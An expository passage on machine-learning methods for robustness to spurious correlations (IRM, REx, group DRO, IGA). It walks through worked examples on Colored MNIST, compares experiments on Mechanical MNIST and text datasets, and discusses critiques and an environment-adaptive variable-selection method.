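Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They gave 25% of the images the wrong label, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. This is the first regime, in which the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than shape does.

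With the usual loss for classifiers, if a rule always gives its answer with confidence c and is right in a share p of cases, the derivative is ln(c/(1 − c)) · (c − p). The penalty is therefore zero when the rule's confidence equals its accuracy, which can't be true of a colour rule in both environments at once.

| | Colour rule, 85% confident | Shape rule, 75% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where colour is right 80% of the time | 0.509 | 0.562 |
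| Loss where colour is right 90% of the time | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| IRM penalty, before multiplying by λ | 0.015 | 0 |
| Variance of the two losses | 0.0075 | 0 |

The colour rule's total loss is lower by 0.28. The shape rule therefore comes out ahead only if λ is above about 19.

The last row of the table is the penalty in risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Its usual form is

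minimise Σ R_e + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m)

for m environments. With β above about 37, the shape rule again has the lower total. The method accepts a higher loss in both training environments in exchange for making the losses equal.

Group DRO would select the colour rule over the shape rule if the two environments were its groups, because the colour rule's worst loss, 0.509, is lower than the shape rule's, 0.562. Group DRO worked on Waterbirds because its groups separated the misaligned pictures from the rest, but both environments here consist mostly of aligned pictures.

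REx also has a version that extends group DRO by allowing negative weights:

minimise the largest value of Σ λ_e · R_e, where the λ_e add up to 1 and none is below λ_min

Weights of 2 and −1 give the loss in an imaginary environment where colour is right 2 × 80% − 90% = 70% of the time. With weights of 8 and −7, the figure is 10%, as in the test images. The method can therefore prepare a model for a much larger shift in the same direction as the difference between the training environments.

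The third penalty, inter-gradient alignment (IGA), comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* They worked out theoretical conditions under which an invariant predictor is the best one for all environments, and derived the method from that theory:

minimise Σ R_e(θ) + λ · trace( Var(∇R₁(θ), …, ∇R_m(θ)) )

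where θ contains all the model's parameters, and the gradient ∇R_e lists how the loss in environment e would change with each of them. The trace adds up the variances of these entries across environments. The penalty is large if a change to the model would help in one environment and hurt in another. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) lists several relatives of IGA, including one that matches the variance of the gradients within each environment.

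On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 17.1% for ordinary training, 22.3% for group DRO with the environments as groups, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for REx with the variance penalty. A network given greyscale digits reached 73.0%. Yuan and colleagues point out that such gains came from choosing the settings on the test environment, so these results partly reflect favourable tuning.

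IRM and REx fail in different circumstances. If the outcome is noisier in one environment, even the correct model has a higher loss there, and REx penalizes that difference. IRM does not, as long as the best prediction for each input stays the same. Krueger and colleagues found that REx did poorly on artificial problems of this kind. But IRM had trouble when the mix of inputs also varied between environments, for example when one had more of certain digits. When this variation was strong, IRM did no better than chance with any of 340 random combinations of settings. REx beat chance with 2% to 24% of them, depending on what varied, so it also needed a fortunate choice of settings.

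### Stretched blocks with a biased sample

Yuan and colleagues tested all three methods on a bias they created by selection. Their dataset, Mechanical MNIST, consists of simulated blocks of material based on pictures of handwritten digits, with the digit 100 times as stiff as the background. The simulation stretches each block equally in both directions, and the network must predict the change in strain energy, the energy the block stores as it deforms.

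Every part of the block affects the energy, so no part of the picture is spurious in itself. Yuan and colleagues instead used the block's total stiffness V, the sum over all 784 pixels, as the spurious feature. They selected block i with a probability proportional to

|r|^(−5 · |yᵢ − sign(r) · Vᵢ|)

where y is the change in energy and both quantities are in standard deviations from their means. The formula is an adaptation of the one that Kuang and colleagues used to test decorrelated weighting. A positive r favours blocks whose energy and total stiffness are equally far above or below average, and a negative r favours the opposite pairing. With r = 15, a block whose two values differ by 0.1 standard deviations is only about a quarter as likely to enter the data as one whose values match exactly.

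The first training environment had 9,800 examples with r = 15, and the second had just 200, with r = −2. Yuan and colleagues held out a fifth of each for validation, which left 160 training examples with the reversed correlation. They trained a simple fully connected network and a convolutional network, each from 15 random starting points, and averaged the predictions. The test sets had r = −5, r = −10 and r = 1. Setting r = 1 selects every block with equal probability and so gives a representative sample. The table gives the root mean squared error. For comparison, the energies in the representative sample have a standard deviation of 47.57.

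| Network and method | Validation | r = −5 | r = −10 | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | 11.96 | 29.54 | 26.63 | 29.21 |
| Simple, IRM | 11.05 | 29.00 | 25.51 | 28.08 |
| Simple, REx | 7.77 | 25.85 | 21.29 | 22.99 |
| Simple, IGA | 7.15 | 16.25 | 15.91 | 18.24 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 5.41 | 10.97 | 10.89 | 13.22 |
| Convolutional, IRM | 5.74 | 10.96 | 10.92 | 13.02 |
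| Convolutional, REx | 5.30 | 11.17 | 11.06 | 13.53 |
| Convolutional, IGA | 6.21 | 10.28 | 10.08 | 11.74 |

IRM performed about the same as ordinary training. IGA cut the simple network's error on representative data by more than a third, but it cut the convolutional network's error by only 11%. Replacing the simple network with the convolutional one helped more than any of the penalties.

Even IGA's large gain may have little to do with invariance. The simple network's validation error fell along with its error on representative data, which was still about two and a half times as high. The network seems more likely to have improved at the task in general than to have stopped using total stiffness. The convolutional network is better evidence, because IGA raised its validation error and lowered its test error. A developer who compared the methods by validation error would have rejected IGA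 here.

A second version of the experiment used letters instead of digits and gave similar results. IGA reduced the simple network's error on representative data from 42.42 to 33.28, and IRM reduced it to 37.05. With the convolutional network, IGA reduced the error only from 28.27 to 27.91, and IRM and REx increased it slightly.

### Texts selected by length and rating

Grunenwald and colleagues had much better results with IRM. Their selection experiments used three text datasets, each of which already contained a spurious feature. In Amazon book reviews, the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the spurious feature was whether its star rating was high or low. In AG News, the task was to classify texts into four topics, and in IMDB film descriptions, it was to tell romances from thrillers. The spurious feature in both was text length.

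The two training environments were equally large, and texts were selected so that 70% were aligned in one and 90% in the other. An aligned film description, for example, was a long romance or a short thriller. Every text in the outside test was misaligned.

| | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution, ordinary training | 84.3% | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| In distribution, IRM | 78.8% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
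| Misaligned texts, ordinary training | 54.4% | 75.6% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned texts, IRM | 72.1% | 83.6% | 70.1% |

IRM raised accuracy on misaligned texts by 8 to 49 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 4.5 to 7.8 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the deployment data, which will rarely be all misaligned. If 80% of the in-distribution Amazon reviews were aligned, as in the two training environments combined, IRM would be the more accurate method wherever fewer than about 61% of reviews are aligned.

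The largest gain, on IMDB, probably depends on wrong labels in the training data. In a separate set of runs, ordinary training scored 54.2% on misaligned film descriptions when the training labels were clean and 20.0% when a fifth of them were wrong. The 20.9% in the table is much closer to the second figure. IRM scored 70.7% with clean labels, a gain of about 17 points, similar to the one on Amazon, and its accuracy hardly changed when labels were wrong. Wrong labels make the text less predictive of the genre label, so ordinary training relies more on length, as expected in the first regime.

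Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the environments differed, keeping the average share of aligned texts at 85%. When the shares were equal, IRM had no difference to detect and did no better than ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start working, and accuracy on misaligned texts tended to rise as the difference grew. The penalty is more sensitive to the size of the difference than these results suggest. If colour predicted the label correctly 82.5% and 87.5% of the time in Colored MNIST, instead of 80% and 90%, the colour rule's penalty would shrink to a quarter, and λ would have to exceed 74 instead of 19.

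In another experiment, they used short biographies to predict which of two professions a person had, such as physician or nurse. They resampled the biographies so that people had the gender more common in their profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then completely reversed the pattern in the test data. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text is less informative and a model is more likely to rely on gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

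The model's reliance on actors' names was harder to remove. The researchers inserted the name of Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler in 5% of film reviews, usually Freeman in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones. The names agreed with the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 30 points higher on reviews with a helpful name than on those with a misleading one. IRM with λ = 100 cut this gap to 5.5 points (72.6% and 67.1%). But accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell by about 4 points, to 71.6%, and accuracy over all three kinds of review fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave slightly higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, at 74.5%, but left the model much more dependent on the names than λ = 100 did.

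The strong penalty also overcorrected for one of the names. Adding Sandler's name to positive reviews made the model about 5 points more accurate on them, while adding Freeman's to negative reviews still made it 15 points less accurate. Averaging these effects partly cancels them, so the model looks less sensitive to the names than it is.

### Why the two studies differ

The data in these two studies differed in size and balance. If a rule is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy will typically be off by 3.4 percentage points in a sample of 160, but by only 0.25 points in a sample of 30,000. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor can be invariant over the true distributions but not over samples from them. A penalty calculated from a small environment may therefore penalize the stable feature too. Yuan and colleagues write the objective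 for ordinary training as the sum of the two environments' average losses. If they implemented it that way, each example in the small environment already counted 49 times as much as one in the large environment, which would have corrected some of the bias before any penalty was added.

The tasks differ in how fully the input determines the outcome. In Mechanical MNIST the picture determines the energy exactly, so selection does not change the best predictor. Krueger and colleagues argue that IRM should not be expected to help in such cases, because a model that uses the whole input is already invariant. A review's text leaves much more uncertainty about whether a reader will find it helpful. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tasks also differ because a continuous outcome can move into a range absent from the training data, whereas a classifier's labels stay the same.

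The models differed as well. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 outputs, which is too simple to memorise tens of thousands of texts. Yuan and colleagues trained entire networks for about 50,000 passes, until the training error was around a tenth of the energies' standard deviation. As all the losses approach zero, the differences between them do too, so the penalties lose their effect, as importance weights do.

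Finally, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on the shifted test distribution, which a developer normally can't do. Yuan and colleagues used only validation data from the training environments, where a penalty that makes the model give up a useful cue lowers accuracy. Choosing λ on the test distribution makes the text results somewhat optimistic, but it doesn't explain why IRM worked there at all, because every value that Grunenwald and colleagues tried in the selection experiments was better than ordinary training, although all four values were large.

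No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, but other tests by Yuan and colleagues help narrow down the explanation. They trained the same networks, with the same tuning procedure, on two environments of 2,500 blocks each that differed only in the stiffness of the digit. When the digit in the second environment was half as stiff as in the first, IRM cut the simple network's error from 92.52 to 44.23. Regression, full training and cautious tuning therefore can't be enough to make IRM fail. Neither can the exact relation between picture and energy, contrary to what Krueger and colleagues would predict. The most likely cause is the tiny second environment, though the kind of shift also differed.

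### Objections and replies

The strongest theoretical criticism of IRM is *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021). For linear models, the paper shows that IRM can fail when there are at least as many spurious features as environments, because a predictor that uses the spurious features can then meet IRM's condition and have a lower loss than the truly invariant one. For nonlinear models, it constructs a predictor that uses the stable features on inputs resembling the training data and the spurious ones almost everywhere else. This predictor's IRM penalty is close to zero in training, but it fails in deployment as badly as an ordinary model.

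Arjovsky and colleagues had already found that the number of environments matters. Their guarantee for linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r requires more than d − r + d/r environments, which is more than 52 for 100 inputs and a rank of 50. They called this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they had no equivalent guarantee for nonlinear models. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the nonlinear problem by training only a linear classifier, and they acknowledged that a fully trained language model might behave differently. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds a simple case in which several predictors are invariant and IRM favours one that generalises worse. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, slightly changed REx's penalty to address gaps in its theory and derived a way to choose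 the penalty's strength.

The practical objection comes from DomainBed, a set of tests published in 2020 by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM. They compared many methods under the same rules and found that none reliably did better than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues added REx to the comparison on four of the datasets, using validation data from the training environments to choose settings.

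| | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

DomainBed holds out each environment in turn and averages the results, so its Colored MNIST scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But they show that IRM and REx lost their large advantage on that dataset when they were not tuned on the test environment.

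One reply is that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact, an argument that Zuo and Wang (2026) attribute to Salaudeen and colleagues in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. Another is that IRM's benefit depends on how the environments are chosen. In a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM helped little when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI, but more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

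Both replies are reasonable, but the second weakens the case for using IRM. A developer has to know what the bias is to build such environments, and can then often rebalance the data or use group DRO instead. IRM is most useful when the sources differ in the right way without anyone arranging it, and neither selection experiment tested that. Zuo and Wang also cite several comparisons that the replies don't cover, in which models restricted to causal features did no better than models that used all features, even when the test environments differed substantially from the training ones.

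### When a spurious feature is worth using

Zuo and Wang explain these results by pointing to causes that nobody has recorded. Their example is

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. C₁ and C₂ cause Y, but the data contain only C₂ and X. X has no influence on Y, so a method that allows only causes would discard it. But X carries information about the missing C₁. In the same way, a laboratory measurement can stand in for a bodily state that doctors can't observe directly.

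A model that uses only C₂ has an expected squared error of 2. The best model with both variables predicts (3C₂ + X)/2 and has an error of 1.5. If X later becomes noisier, perhaps because a laboratory changes its equipment, the error rises to 1.5 + v/4, where v is the variance of the added noise. Using X therefore helps when v is below 2 and hurts when v is above 2, so no fixed choice of variables is best in both cases.

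Zuo and Wang's method chooses variables separately for each environment. It first fits a model to the pooled training data for every candidate set of variables. It then describes each training environment by statistics that don't involve the outcome, such as the standard deviation of X and its correlation with C₂. From these, it learns a rule that links the statistics to the set with the lowest error. In deployment, the method calculates the same statistics from unlabelled data and uses the rule to choose a set.

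They tested it on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather variables as inputs. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction, an older method that keeps only variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, found no such variables and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible model, which adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather statistics, had the lowest error, 30.37.

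In a test of predicting income from census records for 50 states and Puerto Rico, choosing variables lowered the error only from 0.6165 to 0.6140. The flexible model reached 0.6134 when it learned its own summary of each state. With a fixed summary, its error rose to 1.18, mostly because it failed on Alaska, whose statistics were far outside the range of the training states. Choosing among fixed models is safer in such cases because the worst possible result is choosing the wrong model.

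The same approach could work for cows and camels. If the shape cue is right 80% of the time, the background is the better cue wherever more than 80% of the photographs are aligned. A developer can't measure the aligned share directly without labels, but it determines how often the two cues agree. When 80% of photographs are aligned, the cues agree in 68% of them, so the developer could count the agreements on a new farm and use the background only if the cues agree in more than 68% of photographs.

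This works only if the shape cue is as reliable on the new farm as before. Suppose the cues agree in 58% of photographs. If the picture quality is as usual, about 63% of photographs are aligned, and the developer should rely on shape. If the camera works at dusk and shape is right only 60% of the time, 90% are aligned, and the developer should rely on the background. Zuo and Wang's method has the same limit. They prove that if noise in the missing cause and noise in its stand-in have the same effect on the recorded inputs, no rule based on unlabelled data can choose correctly in both cases. A few dozen labelled photographs from the new farm would be enough to tell which cue works better there.
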